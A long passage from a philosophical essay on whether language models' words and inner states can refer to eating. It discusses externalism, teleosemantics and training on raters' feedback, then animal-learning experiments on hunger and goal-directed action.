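Mandelkern and Linzen think that models' ordinary-seeming conversation counts in favor of their membership in our speech community, but they don't claim to have settled the matter. They argue against the view that a model can't refer because it has only ever received strings of symbols. If they are right, a model's word "apple" can refer to apples even though the model has never tasted one, and the same would go for "eat".

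Mandelkern and Linzen end with Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the world is a screen that shows text and responds to his brainwaves, and he learns to hold conversations through it. They expect most people to agree that Izzy can refer to Peano. That seems right, but Izzy is a less convincing stand-in for a model when the word is "eat", because he has a human body that needs food. He also wants things, since in one message he demands to be let out.

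### Whether a word's history is enough

In *Language Models and Externalism* (2025), Ostertag replied that a word's history doesn't generally explain why it refers to one thing rather than another. He starts from the theory that asking why something happened means asking why it happened rather than something else. Suppose John has untreated syphilis, and José and Maryan don't. If John develops paresis, a disease that only people with untreated syphilis can get, his syphilis explains why he developed it rather than José or Maryan.

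A word's history can pass this test. "Water" refers to H₂O rather than XYZ because people on Earth used the word around H₂O and never around XYZ. But Ostertag asks why "water" refers to H₂O rather than to oxygen. Every glass of water also contains oxygen, so the word's history connects it to both.

"Eat" has the same problem. People who learned the word by watching someone eat usually also saw that person open their mouth and swallow. The word's history connects it to all three actions, so that history doesn't by itself explain why "eat" refers to eating rather than to swallowing.

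Ostertag considers whether the problem for "water" could be solved by saying that the rest of us defer to chemists, who use the word only for pure samples of H₂O. But chemists also ask for a glass of water at lunch, and even in the laboratory they use the word more strictly for some experiments than for others. Something has to determine which of their uses we defer to, and it is hard to see what could do this without bringing back speakers' beliefs and intentions, which the simple appeal to history was meant to avoid.

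This is a good objection to the idea that history is enough, but it applies to people as much as to models. People refer to eating, so something must single it out, perhaps what they notice, want or intend. A defender of models can say that people have already settled what the word refers to, and that a model takes over the word with its referent. The defender then has to explain what taking over a word requires. Kripke thinks it requires an intention. Ostertag accepts that models' words could in principle refer if models had such intentions, or if borrowing a word didn't require any, but he doubts that either is the case.

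### Butlin's distinction between language models and chatbots

In 2021, Patrick Butlin argued that language models could not possess the concepts needed to understand human language, but that chatbots could. His reason was that the two kinds of system have different tasks. GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, had the task of continuing a text, so it needed information only about words. Now take a chatbot that prepares patients for surgery. It has to find out whether a patient has eaten, and it can get this wrong even if every sentence it produces sounds natural. It therefore has a use for an inner state that keeps track of eating itself. (Butlin relies here on teleosemantics, the view that what a state represents depends on its function.)

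Externalism then explains how the chatbot could share *our* concept of eating. Suppose it doesn't count a milkshake as something eaten, and a nurse tells it that a milkshake counts for this purpose. If it changes its use of the word to match hers, it defers to her much as Burge's patient defers to his doctor.

Today the same neural network does both jobs, so Butlin's distinction no longer separates two kinds of machine. It might still separate pretraining from later training, in which case a model could have a concept of eating only after the later training.

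Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, thinks it would be odd for the later stage of training to make this difference, because learning to predict text already gives a model most of the abilities that lead people to wonder whether it means anything. He thinks the further training adds relatively little. But on Butlin's reasoning, the size of the improvement doesn't matter. A small amount of training could give a model a new task if it rewarded the model for being right about eating.

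It is less clear that human feedback does this. A person who doesn't know that raw kidney beans are poisonous may prefer a confident answer that says they are safe. The feedback then rewards the model for sounding right. Butlin's distinction is therefore still useful for asking how developers trained a particular chatbot, but knowing that a model is a chatbot is no longer enough to answer the question. According to Grindrod, Butlin has since modified his 2021 position.

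### From names and fruit to a verb

Externalists built their theory on names such as "Peano" and on words for natural kinds, such as "water" and "elm". Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, argue that the theory fits only a narrow class of words. They point out that every word has a history of use, but it is unclear what thing the history of "democracy" would lead back to. "Here" usually refers to the speaker's location, and a model has no obvious location.

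Baggio and Murphy's example closest to "eat" is the verb "chase". John and James are hunting each other. John chases James athletically but not skillfully, while James chases John skillfully but not athletically. No single event could be both skillful and unskillful, so they conclude that these descriptions have more to do with human thought than with the external world. An externalist can reply that there are two chases. If two snakes are trying to swallow each other, one may be eating quickly and the other slowly, and that is no reason to doubt that "eat" refers to something snakes do.

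Putnam himself mentions a more serious limit, which is that some words, such as "chair", involve no division of linguistic labor. "Eat" seems to be another, because almost everyone can recognize eating without relying on experts. Its meaning also doesn't seem to depend on a hidden nature, as the meaning of "water" does, since we can say that a toddler ate a coin even though it gave her no nourishment.

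But people can still defer to others about ordinary words. Burge also described someone who thinks that sofas are religious objects, and sofas, like chairs, are not a natural kind. A patient on a drip might tell a nurse that he has eaten, because he thinks that any way of getting nourishment counts. If she corrects him, he will probably accept that he was wrong rather than insist that he was using the word in his own sense.

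So externalism can cover "eat", but the case is weaker than for "Peano". The patient knows what eating is and needs help only with an unusual example. Luke knows nothing about Peano, but he knows what a person is and what it means to prove something. A text-only model would have to borrow the referents of "eat" and of all the words around it. The theory doesn't rule this out, but none of the standard examples involves a speaker who borrows the referents of all their words.

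If models' words refer, a model that writes that raw kidney beans are safe to eat has written something false. Baggio and Murphy want to be able to say this too, although they hold that neither the model nor its words refer. They suggest that the model's text is *about* whatever it would be about if a person had written it. The statement is then about beans and eating, so we can call it false without assuming that the model has any connection to either.

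### Whether meaning requires intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that an output has a literal meaning only if whatever produced it had certain intentions. They conclude that models' outputs are meaningless because models can't plausibly have those intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first premise with ambiguous words. In their example, Sita sees something in a window, mistakes it for a flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and assumes she means that kind of bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would still judge her statement false. If so, her intention determined what "bat" meant, even though her listeners had a more sensible interpretation. "The chicken is ready to eat" is similarly ambiguous, since it can mean that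 the bird is hungry or that dinner is ready.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend this to unambiguous words. Any string of letters could mean anything in some possible language, so a speaker has to latch on to the conventions of a particular language. A child can do this without thinking about conventions, as long as her concept of eating leads her to say "eat".

Mandelkern and Linzen also consider whether a speaker needs certain intentions to refer. They reject the idea that Luke must intend to refer to whoever fits his beliefs, since that person is Gödel, and Luke isn't referring to Gödel. They find it more plausible that a speaker needs an implicit intention to use words as the community does. They leave open whether models have such intentions, and warn against holding models to a higher standard than children.

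Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that models fall short even of this. Training teaches a model which tokens go together, and it would work in much the same way on sequences of amino acids. They also say that the vector for "bat" is the same whether the text concerns animals or cricket, so it can't encode an intention to refer to one of them. This last point is true only of the initial vector. As Grindrod explains, a modern language model replaces each word's initial vector with new ones that reflect the surrounding text. The vectors for "The chicken is ready to eat" can therefore differ between a recipe and a story about a hungry hen. This removes one reason for denying that a model could have intentions, though it doesn't show that the model has any.

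Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that deferring to other speakers itself takes an intention, so an externalist can't do without intentions by saying that a model defers to the people it learned from. They quote Kripke's example of someone who hears the name "Napoleon" from people talking about the emperor and gives it to a pet aardvark. That person now uses the name for the aardvark, so getting a word from other people isn't enough to get its referent. They add that a general intention to follow the community wouldn't settle which kind of bat a speaker means.

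Hattiangadi and Schoubye allow an exception. If Sita overhears the remark about the bat without knowing which kind the speaker meant, she can still report, "Someone said that a bat is stuck in the window." The earlier speaker's intention determines what "bat" means in her report, and Sita may not know what she has literally said. They think such cases are rare among people. A defender of models could say that a model is always in Sita's position, although it learned "eat" from millions of speakers instead of one. But Sita knows that she is reporting someone else's words.

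Hattiangadi and Schoubye also use a case similar to the distant planet whose sentences match ours, and they conclude from it that models don't respond to meaning. An externalist can agree that the two models would be identical inside and still say that their words refer to different things, as the words of Oscar and his double do.

If the outputs are meaningless, we need to explain why people learn so much from them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that readers supply an "ersatz" meaning by treating the text as if a competent speaker had written it. This helps readers when the text is true under that interpretation. But it also follows that a chatbot that tells someone to eat raw kidney beans has said nothing false, because its output has no meaning. That is hard to accept, which is a reason to reexamine the first premise.

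### Starting from theories of language

Grindrod rejects that premise. He thinks we should start with theories of what makes words meaningful, not with the conditions for having meaningful mental states, as philosophers usually do, because the question is whether the model uses words meaningfully. Intentions may have been needed to set up the conventions of English, but it doesn't follow that every later use of an English word needs one.

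Grindrod adapts the philosopher Gareth Evans's theory of names, in which "producers" deal with a thing directly and keep the shared information about it up to date, while "consumers" rely on that information. Durian growers are producers and Marta is a consumer, but both fully count as users of the word "durian". Grindrod suggests that models are consumers of every word they use. This would make them very unusual users of "eat", because practically every human speaker is a producer for that word.

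Evans required speakers to intend to take part in a shared practice of using a name, but Grindrod explores a version of the theory without that requirement. He then needs another way to deal with ambiguity. One proposal is that later events can settle what a word meant. If "The chicken is ready to eat" leads to a conversation about setting the table, the sentence was about dinner. He also considers Ruth Millikan's view that a word's meaning depends on the function that has kept people using it. Grindrod doesn't claim to have proved either theory, and he accepts that words like "that" remain difficult for his approach. He does show that the theory that every meaningful word needs an intention behind it is disputed.

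### Referring to eating and understanding it

If externalists are right, a model's lack of contact with food doesn't by itself prevent its word "eat" from referring to eating. This removes one reason for accepting premise 3, that a machine trained only on text has no concept connected with eating in the required way. But premise 3 is about a concept, and words can refer even when the machine that produced them has no concept of what they refer to, as when a photocopier prints a menu. Mandelkern and Linzen argue only about words, and they set aside whether the model itself refers to anything.

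Burge's argument concerns concepts, but the patient in his example already has beliefs about his illness and worries about his thigh. The community helps to determine what those thoughts are about. It doesn't follow that a system without thoughts would acquire some by using the community's words.

Even a concept that refers to eating might give a model very little understanding. Marta could refer to durians after reading one false sentence about them. If she later visits an orchard, learns how durians grow and tastes one, she will understand the word much better, but it will refer to the same fruit as before. Referring to eating may still be necessary for understanding "eat", as Butlin's condition requires.

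## Whether an inner state can be about eating because of what it is for

Teleosemantics is the view that an inner state represents what evolution or learning selected it to track or respond to. This could explain what would make a state inside a language model, or inside the dog, about eating. A model may borrow the referent of the word "eat" from people who eat, but that doesn't explain what its inner states are about, and the dog has borrowed no words. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, theories of this kind are meant to make it less mysterious that mental states are about things, usually on the assumption that everything is physical.

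The explanation relies on a biological idea of function. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function. On the dominant account, this is because past hearts kept animals alive by pumping, which is why hearts still exist. Coelho Mollo and Millière explain that some neurons in the visual system likewise have the function of detecting edges, because evolution kept them for their connection with edges. If one fires when there is no edge, it fails to perform its function and misrepresents the scene. Function therefore explains how a state can be wrong, which correlation alone can't do. Cojocariu points out that tree rings carry information about a tree's age, but nobody thinks they have content.

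### Speck, fly or frog food

The standard example in this literature is a frog catching flies. When something small and dark moves past the frog, cells in its eye fire and its tongue shoots out. The frog usually catches a fly, but it will also snap at a small metal pellet, and philosophers disagree about whether that is a mistake. It is a mistake if the frog's inner state represents a fly or food, but not if the state represents a small, dark, moving thing, because the pellet is one.

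Umeå University's *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, a notice for a talk, describes representations as states that some mechanisms have evolved to produce and others to consume. Ruth Millikan decides what a state represents by looking at its consumers, which in the frog are the systems that aim the tongue and swallow the catch. Their use of the state helped frogs in the past only when the catch was nourishing, so she says the state represents frog food. Karen Neander looks at the producers, the cells that process what the frog sees. These cells respond to size, shape and movement but can't detect nutritional value, so she says the state represents a small, dark, moving thing. She argues that this fits how biologists explain frog vision.

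Fred Dretske thought that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. But he also thought that if a creature has only one way of detecting something, we have no good reason to say that its state is about the thing itself rather than the sign it relies on. We have better reason if the creature has several ways of detecting the thing and can learn new ones. A dog can recognize dinner by its smell, the sight of the bowl or the sound of a tin opening, and it can learn that a new sound means dinner too. These signs have little in common except the food, so a state that they all produce is more plausibly about food. On this view, the dog is a better example for premise 1 than the frog.

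Jerry Fodor objected that natural selection can't determine whether the frog's inner state is about flies or about small, dark, moving things. Nearly all the small, dark, moving things frogs met where they evolved were flies. A frog that snapped at such things was therefore nearly always snapping at flies, and it had the same number of offspring whichever way we describe what it did.

One reply distinguishes the things that get selected from the property they are selected *for*. Elliott Sober's example is a toy with holes that let only the smallest balls through. If all the smallest balls are green, the toy selects green balls, but it selects them for being small. This distinction helps exclude properties that played no part in the frog's survival. But the frog got food by catching flies, and it caught flies by snapping at small, dark, moving things. Each step helped it survive, so the frog's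 inner state could still be about a speck, a fly or food. Choosing between these requires a further principle, such as Millikan's or Neander's.

Millikan's principle is the best support for the claim about wanting food. If she is right, the frog's state is about food because frogs need food, and something similar should hold for the dog. She also argues that simple signals often describe and direct at once. When a hen calls her chicks to food, the call means both that there is food here and that they should come and eat. A hungry dog's state could have the same double content, which would make it about eating as well as food. The referential reading of premise 1 needs something like this.

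On Neander's account, the frog's visual state is about specks, so something else in the animal must connect it with food. Even on Millikan's account, the frog doesn't have a concept, because it can't use the state to think that whales eat krill. Her principle doesn't exclude machines. It requires that something used the state, and that past success in using it explains why the state is still there. Hunger is one way to meet this requirement, and training might be another.

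### Two conditions for a language model

Coelho Mollo and Millière draw two conditions from theories of this kind. A state is about something in the world if it stands in the right causal and informational relations to that thing, and if a history of selection has given it the function of carrying that information.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that text links a model to the world indirectly, because the way people write about eating reflects how eating goes. A recipe mentions washing the rice, then boiling it, then eating it, in the order these things happen. (Their own example of this kind of ordering is Caesar's "Veni, vidi, vici".) A model trained on such text picks up information about meals that it never observed. They compare this with what most people know about enriched uranium, which is as secondhand as Marta's knowledge of durians. In their 2026 blog post, they concede that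 a text-only model differs substantially from animals because it depends on other people for *all* its links to the world.

The second condition is harder to meet. Training rewards a model for predicting the next token, and whether a prediction succeeds depends only on the text. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore distinguish this immediate function from further functions that a model performs *by* predicting tokens, such as describing the world correctly. The frog likewise gets food by snapping at specks.

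Their main argument concerns the stage of training in which developers reward preferred answers:

1. Developers reward answers partly for being factually accurate.
2. Whether an answer is accurate depends on how the world is.
3. So this training favors inner states that carry information about the world, where the information helps the model answer accurately.
4. These states persist because they carry the information, which makes carrying it their function.
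5. So they represent the things that the information is about.

A model's states can represent food even if the model isn't accurate most of the time. Prey animals often react to predators that aren't there, because a false alarm does them less harm than being eaten, and their states still represent predators. Likewise, a model's false answer about food can misrepresent food. Coelho Mollo and Millière limit the argument to subjects in which developers emphasized accuracy. They add that rewards for helpful and harmless answers may work in a similar way, since whether advice helps or harms someone also depends on the world.

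### What prediction alone could select

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that pretraining can sometimes be enough. Each fact can be described in many ways. For example, the fact that the death cap mushroom is deadly affects the wording of field guides, hospital reports and detective novels. A model could memorize all these sentences separately, or it could develop one inner state that carries the information that the mushroom is poisonous and use it for all of them. The second option uses much less of the model's limited capacity.

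Training a model to predict text is mathematically equivalent to searching for the most compact code for that text. An ideal code uses −log₂ p bits to store a token to which the model gave probability p. If a model gives "poisonous" a probability of 1/16, storing the word takes 4 bits. If its inner state carries the fact that the story is about a death cap, and this raises the probability to 1/2, the word takes 1 bit. The same fact saves bits again in every sentence that depends on it, so training favors states that carry such facts.

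The best evidence comes from a small model called Othello-GPT. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained it to predict legal moves from written records of the board game Othello, without telling it the rules or showing it a board. They found that its inner states encoded the position of the pieces. Neel Nanda and colleagues then changed the part of the model's state that marked a piece as "yours" so that it marked the piece as "mine", and the model's predictions changed to fit the altered board. So the model uses these states to choose its next move, and they don't merely correlate with the position.

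But every record of an Othello game follows the same few rules, while text about eating includes jokes, bad advice and fairy tales like Snow White, in which an apple is poisoned. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that outside games, prediction alone probably produces such states only in limited areas.

Coelho Mollo and Millière also consider learning from examples in a prompt. Someone might give a model five descriptions of mushrooms labeled "safe" or "poisonous" and ask about a sixth. Some research suggests that a model working through such examples does something like training, though its parameters don't change. They think the model could acquire a temporary function this way. This is the least convincing part of their case, because functions were supposed to explain why a state has persisted, and nothing the model learns from the prompt persists once it has finished.

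### Why neither images nor a body would settle it

On this account, images and bodies matter only if they change what training selects for. CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, has processed many photographs of meals. Coelho Mollo and Millière still consider it a poor candidate for referential grounding, the connection that makes a state about something in the world, because they think nothing in its training gave its states functions that involve the world. This seems surprisingly strict, since if learning to predict Othello moves can select for states that track the board, learning to match pictures with captions might also select for states that track whether someone in a picture is eating.

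Coelho Mollo and Millière give SayCan as an example of a system in which having a body adds nothing to the language model's grounding. The model breaks an instruction into steps and a robot carries them out. Suppose someone asks for a snack and the robot drops it. The language model doesn't learn from the failure, so what its states are about doesn't change. But developers train newer models, such as RT-2 and OpenVLA, on the robot's actions as well as on text and images. A state can then persist because it helped the robot grasp an apple. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that this could strengthen a model's grounding.

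So they think a model needs neither images nor a body, because a text-only model could have the right training history. Even having both would not be enough, in their view, because a model could have them without that history.

### Edibility or the raters' approval

Suppose developers train a text-only model to say whether a mushroom is safe to eat. A user describes one with a greenish cap, white gills, a ring around the stem and a cup at its base. The right answer is that it's probably a death cap and could kill. Human raters reward the model for right answers and penalize it for wrong ones. Eventually the model develops an inner state that determines whether it says "safe". We can ask whether training selected this state for tracking edibility or for tracking what raters approve of.

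As with the frog, the two usually coincide, but they differ when the raters are wrong. People in central and eastern Europe used to eat the brown roll-rim mushroom, and many came to no harm. Doctors later found that eating it repeatedly can set off an immune reaction that destroys red blood cells and can be fatal. Raters who grew up eating it might well reward the model for calling it safe.

| Mushroom | Safe to eat? | What the raters believe | If raters judge the answer "safe" | If medical evidence decides |
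|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chanterelle, cooked | Yes | Safe | Reward | Reward |
| Death cap | No | Deadly | Penalty | Penalty |
| Brown roll-rim | No | Safe | Reward | Penalty |

Training on the first two mushrooms can't distinguish between the possibilities. The third suggests that approval is what counts when raters do the judging, because the training would have changed if the raters had believed something different, but not if only the mushrooms had been different.

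Millikan's principle seems to make this problem worse for the model. It connects the frog's state with eating because using that state successfully required food. Successful use of the model's state required raters' approval, so the same principle would connect that state with pleasing raters.

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* reaches a similar conclusion about fine-tuning in general. It argues that a pretrained model's states represent which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects them toward human beliefs rather than toward the world. It also argues that a system can understand things without representing the world directly, so its conclusion about content isn't an argument against understanding. Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, also denies that language models represent the world directly. He thinks they represent a class of text that their makers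 have defined as appropriate. For the mushroom model, that would be the answers its developers consider good.

Coelho Mollo and Millière's account suggests a reply. The raters approve of "safe" for chanterelles because field guides list them as edible, and the guides do so because people ate them and stayed well. So the model's state led to approval by carrying information about edibility, much as the frog gets food by snapping at specks. Animals also learn from stand-ins for nourishment, such as taste. A dog learns where to look for food partly because the food tastes good, and a sweetener without calories can reward a rat as sugar does. We don't conclude that animals represent only tastes. The pleasure of sweetness evolved because sweet things were usually nourishing, and developers use raters because their judgments are usually accurate. If the developers learned about the roll-rim, they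 would correct the raters.

How strong this reply is depends on the training. It works well if raters check each answer against reliable sources. It works better still if the training also covers many mushrooms like the roll-rim and medical evidence decides the reward, because a state that tracked only popular opinion would then reduce the model's reward. The reply is weak if raters simply prefer answers that sound expert.

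Coelho Mollo and Millière regard worries about exactly what a state represents as misguided, because they treat theories of representation as scientific explanations. That seems reasonable when the choice is between "fly" and "frog food", since either description connects the frog with the insect in front of it. It is less satisfying when the choice is between eating and the raters' approval. That approval is also outside the text, so a state that tracked it would still support the general claim that models represent more than text, but the state wouldn't be about eating.

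### Criticism of the argument in 2026

Cojocariu says that teleosemantics became credible because of animals like the frog, whose lives depend on what their inner states track. A frog that keeps misjudging flies starves, but nothing comparable happens to a language model that misjudges mushrooms. The model's standard of success comes from raters who have bodies and have eaten. In his view, the model relies on their connection with the world and has none of its own.

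Truffle hunting suggests that an inner state can be about something even when someone else sets the standard for success. A pig that digs for truffles wants to eat them, while a truffle dog usually works for a treat, and its handler decides which finds to reward. The dog's standard comes from people who want truffles, but the dog is still looking for truffles, or at least for their smell.

The dog does smell the truffle, though, and Cojocariu's other objection is that a text-only model has no such link with mushrooms. The frog has this kind of link with the fly, since the cells in its eye stop firing if someone takes the fly away. Eating was among the distant causes of the text the model learned from, but Cojocariu denies that this is the kind of causal relation teleosemantics was designed for. He imagines settlers on Mars who bring a model trained on Earth. The settlers soon stop thinking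 of "outside" as a place to get fresh air, because going out unprotected would kill them. The model keeps suggesting going outside for fresh air until someone trains it on new text.

The Mars example shows that the model's information can be badly out of date. But a person who slept through the journey might make the same suggestion on waking, and we would say they had a false belief about the air outside. Being out of date is a way of being wrong about something, so it doesn't show that the model's states are about nothing. The model's lack of any contact at all is a better objection. The comparison with uranium doesn't fully answer it, because people who have never been near uranium have handled other metals. The Tianzi mountains weren't quite a parallel case for the same reason.

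Cojocariu's own view is that an animal's connection with its food comes before any representation. A cat tracks a mouse without words or inner descriptions, and a child has met many cats before she learns the word "cat", which then attaches to the connection she already has. This view is attractive for "eat", because babies feed for months before they say anything. It supports premise 2, since the word would depend on the earlier connection. But people also learn words such as "durian" before they meet the thing, so the view holds at most for the words we learn first.

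Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, accepts much of Coelho Mollo and Millière's account but thinks it makes the mistake of "referential atomism", which is treating reference too simply, as a link between one word and one thing. We judge whether other people are referring to something by what they can do with the word, such as drawing distinctions, accepting corrections and explaining how things are related. Rhee calls this pattern of abilities a "referential profile". For "safe to eat", it would include knowing that morels are poisonous raw and that one person can be allergic to a food another eats happily.

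Rhee thinks training turns traces of such profiles in text into numerical relations inside a model. Language models may therefore have a derivative form of reference, without perceiving or understanding anything. On this account, researchers can look for a whole profile rather than only a single "edible" state. Finding one wouldn't settle whether it is about edibility or about approval, because a model that had learned only what experts tend to say about morels could show much of the same pattern.

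In a comment on Coelho Mollo and Millière's Brains Blog post, Wolfgang Stegemann objected that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it, and that more complicated causes don't change this. Another reader, Wojciech Kryszak, added that engineers also tune simple devices, such as oven temperature controllers, to guide successful behavior, and asked what makes a language model different. Coelho Mollo and Millière didn't reply there before comments closed.

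Their paper has an answer to the first comment, because it doesn't claim that language models understand anything. The neurons that represent edges don't understand edges either. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what referential grounding achieves if it isn't evidence of understanding. In the argument about eating, referential grounding would weaken premise 3. A defender of teleosemantics could accept that the oven's controller represents temperature. That sounds odd only if we assume that whatever represents something must have a mind.

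In the post, Coelho Mollo and Millière themselves raise a further difficulty. If models do have states with content, that content may be partly or wholly "alien", because their training is so unlike an animal's life. The mushroom model might sort mushrooms by a property that matches "safe to eat" for most species but doesn't correspond to any human concept. The model would then represent something in the world but still fail Butlin's condition, which requires a concept that refers to the same thing as our word.

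## What wanting food shows about having a concept of eating

According to premise 1, an agent that wants food and acts to get it has inner states connected with eating itself. A hungry dog makes this seem obvious. The dog needs energy, presumably feels hungry, and wants the food in its bowl, but it may or may not be thinking about eating.

Needing energy, being hungry, wanting to eat and thinking about eating don't always occur together. A marathon runner at the finish line needs energy but may feel too sick to be hungry. Matthen, in *Hunger, homeostasis, and desire*, gives examples of hunger that doesn't depend on need. People get hungry at their usual mealtimes, or because they wrongly believe that they ate little at the last meal, and some antipsychotic drugs cause hunger as a side effect. He also points out that boredom can make someone want to eat without making them hungry. A cook who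 plans a wedding menu straight after lunch is thinking about eating but may not want to eat.

| | Needs energy | Feels hunger | Wants food | Thinks about eating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterium swimming toward sugar | Yes | No | No | No |
| Newborn rooting for the breast | Yes | Probably | Rooting doesn't show it | No sign of it |
| Rat pressing a lever for pellets | Yes | Probably | Often | Disputed |
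| Adult reading a menu | Sooner or later | Often | Usually | Yes |

The bacterium *E. coli* swims in a fairly straight line for about a second, tumbles, and sets off in a random direction. If the concentration of sugar has risen over the last few seconds, it waits longer before tumbling, so on average it drifts toward the sugar. In 1969 the biochemist Julius Adler showed that these bacteria also swim toward some chemicals that fit their receptors but that they can hardly use as food. The need for energy explains why this mechanism evolved, but the bacterium can swim toward sugar without any inner state that represents getting fed.

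When something touches a newborn's cheek, the baby turns toward it and opens its mouth, a response called rooting. The psychologists Philippe Rochat and Susan Hespos reported in 1997 that newborns rooted about three times as often when an experimenter's finger touched their cheek as when their own hand did, so rooting is not a response to touch alone. But a baby could root this way without expecting milk, and newborns root even toward a finger, which provides none.

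### When an action has a goal

It is harder to say whether a rat that presses a lever wants food, because it can't tell us. In 1990, the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed a definition that experimenters can apply to animals. An action is goal-directed if it depends on two things:

1. the agent's knowledge that the action brings about a certain outcome;
2. how much the agent now values that outcome.

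Heyes and Dickinson treat these as a belief and a desire, as in everyday explanations of what people do. Ana opens the fridge because she believes it contains soup and wants some. If she learned that the soup was in the oven, or lost her appetite, she would leave the fridge shut.

Running toward food doesn't always meet the first condition. In an experiment that Wayne Hershberger published in 1986, a food bowl moved in the same direction as a hungry chick but twice as fast. Running toward the bowl drove it away, but if the chick had walked away, the bowl would soon have caught up. Most of the chicks kept chasing it. They were hungry, but their running didn't depend on whether it brought them closer to the food. A dog that goes after its bowl when someone moves it might be doing the same thing, so the chase is weaker evidence of wanting than it looks.

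Rats do better with levers, pressing less if pellets start to arrive just as often without a press. *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward*, a review of this research, reports that rodents, primates and some birds are extremely sensitive to changes of this kind. This sensitivity is evidence for the first condition. To test the second, experimenters have to change how much the animal values the food without letting it learn anything new about the lever.

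### Making rats ill

Adams and Dickinson, in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, did this in 1981. Their method, which psychologists call outcome devaluation, had three stages:

1. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one kind of food. They also received a second kind, which came whether or not they pressed.
2. The experimenters made the rats ill after they ate one of the foods, by injecting them with lithium chloride. Some rats became ill after the food they had worked for, and others after the free food. Over several rounds, the rats went off the food that came before the illness.
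3. The rats went back to the lever, which no longer produced anything.

Rats that had come to dislike the food they had worked for pressed less than rats that had come to dislike the free food. They couldn't have learned during the test that pressing now led to something nasty, because no food arrived. Illness in general couldn't explain the difference either, because both groups had been ill. The rats that pressed less had learned on one occasion that pressing brought a certain food and on another that this food was bad, and they behaved as if they had put the two together.

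A rat that only had a habit of pressing whenever it saw the lever would have pressed as before, since nothing had weakened the habit. In 1982, Adams found that long training produces this behaviour. Rats that had made 100 rewarded presses pressed less after he devalued the food, but rats that had made 500 did not. A person who has given up biscuits may likewise open the biscuit tin when passing it. Two rats can therefore press the same lever in the same way when only one does so because it wants the pellets.

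The rats might instead have come to dislike the lever itself because it reminded them of the food. In 1996, Dickinson and colleagues tested this with a hanging pole that rats could push one way for one food and the opposite way for another. After the experimenters devalued one of the foods, the rats pushed less often in the direction that had earned it. A dislike of the pole would have reduced pushing in both directions.

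Bowers and Timberlake (2018) object to the stronger conclusion, drawn by some researchers, that an animal whose actions fit its motives must understand cause and effect. They say that simply assuming this avoids the question of whether the animal understands its actions as interventions. A rat might know that presses go with pellets without knowing that its presses cause the pellets to come. This doubt about causation is reasonable, but it doesn't affect the finding that matters for premise 1, which is that the rat has an inner state that carries information about a particular food while the food is absent, and that this state affects what the rat does.

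This doesn't show that the rat represents the pellets *as food*. Illness puts an animal off a certain taste or smell, so the rat's state could be about that taste or smell without representing nourishment or eating.

### Learning what food is worth

The illness experiment has a complication. The lecture slides *Preference vs Aversion* describe a 1991 experiment in which Bernard Balleine and Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for sugar solution. They then made some of the rats ill immediately after drinking it and others after a delay. The delayed illness didn't put the rats off the solution. Before the test, half of each group drank the sugar solution again and the other half drank water.

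| When the rats became ill | What they drank before the test | Did they press less? |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | Sugar solution | Yes |
| Immediately | Water | No |
| After a delay | Sugar solution | No |
| After a delay | Water | No |

Illness alone didn't stop the rats from working for the sugar solution. They stopped only after they had tasted it again and, presumably, found it disgusting. The rats in Adams and Dickinson's experiment had the chance to taste the food again during the repeated rounds of eating and illness. Similarly, someone who was sick after a plate of prawns might order them again a week later and be disgusted only at the first mouthful.

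Hunger works in a similar way. In *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues trained hungry rats to press a lever for food pellets, then made them less hungry and tested them with no pellets available. The rats still pressed about as much as before, unless they had previously eaten the pellets when they weren't hungry. Likewise, rats that learn to press when they are well fed don't immediately press more when they become hungry.

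In a related experiment, hungry rats learned to get food pellets with one action and sugar water with another, using a lever and a chain. When the experimenters made the rats thirsty instead of hungry, the rats favored the action for sugar water only if they had already drunk sugar water while thirsty. Psychologists call this *incentive learning*. An animal has to find out, by eating or drinking something, how good it is in a given bodily state.

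*Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* points out an odd result in a study that Balleine published in 1992. After pressing the lever, the rats had to push open a flap to reach the food. Rats trained hungry and tested full pressed the lever often but didn't go to the tray to collect the food they had earned. Rats trained full and tested hungry pressed slowly but visited the tray often.

In *Motivational control of goal-directed action*, Dickinson and Balleine explain findings like these by distinguishing two processes. Signals that go with food, such as its smell, affect an animal according to its present state, even if it has never experienced the food in that state. But the animal has to learn the value of a *goal* in each state. *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* suggests that how far an action is from the food also matters. It proposes that the brain's predictions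 of bodily events such as tasting food fade within seconds or after a few intervening steps, while a learned sense that an action is worth doing can last much longer. The smell of the tray is a simpler possible explanation, though a later experiment also found that experience mattered more for actions further removed from the food.

People are supposed to be an exception, but the evidence is hard to interpret. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* says that people and other animals who have eaten one food until they are full will not work for it the first time they have the chance, though they will usually still work for other foods. Yet anyone who has eaten a food until they were full of it has, by the last few mouthfuls, tasted it when full. They have had exactly the experience that the rats needed. (People can also work out from general knowledge that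 lunch will make them less keen on dinner, but those who shop when hungry often forget to.)

### Whether hunger is a desire

If hunger affects lever pressing only through earlier meals, feeling hungry and wanting food are different. Patrick Butlin drew a stronger conclusion in *Why Hunger is not a Desire* (2017). He argued that hunger is a basic drive and not a desire, because the incentive learning experiments suggest that drives and desires don't affect what an animal does in the same way.

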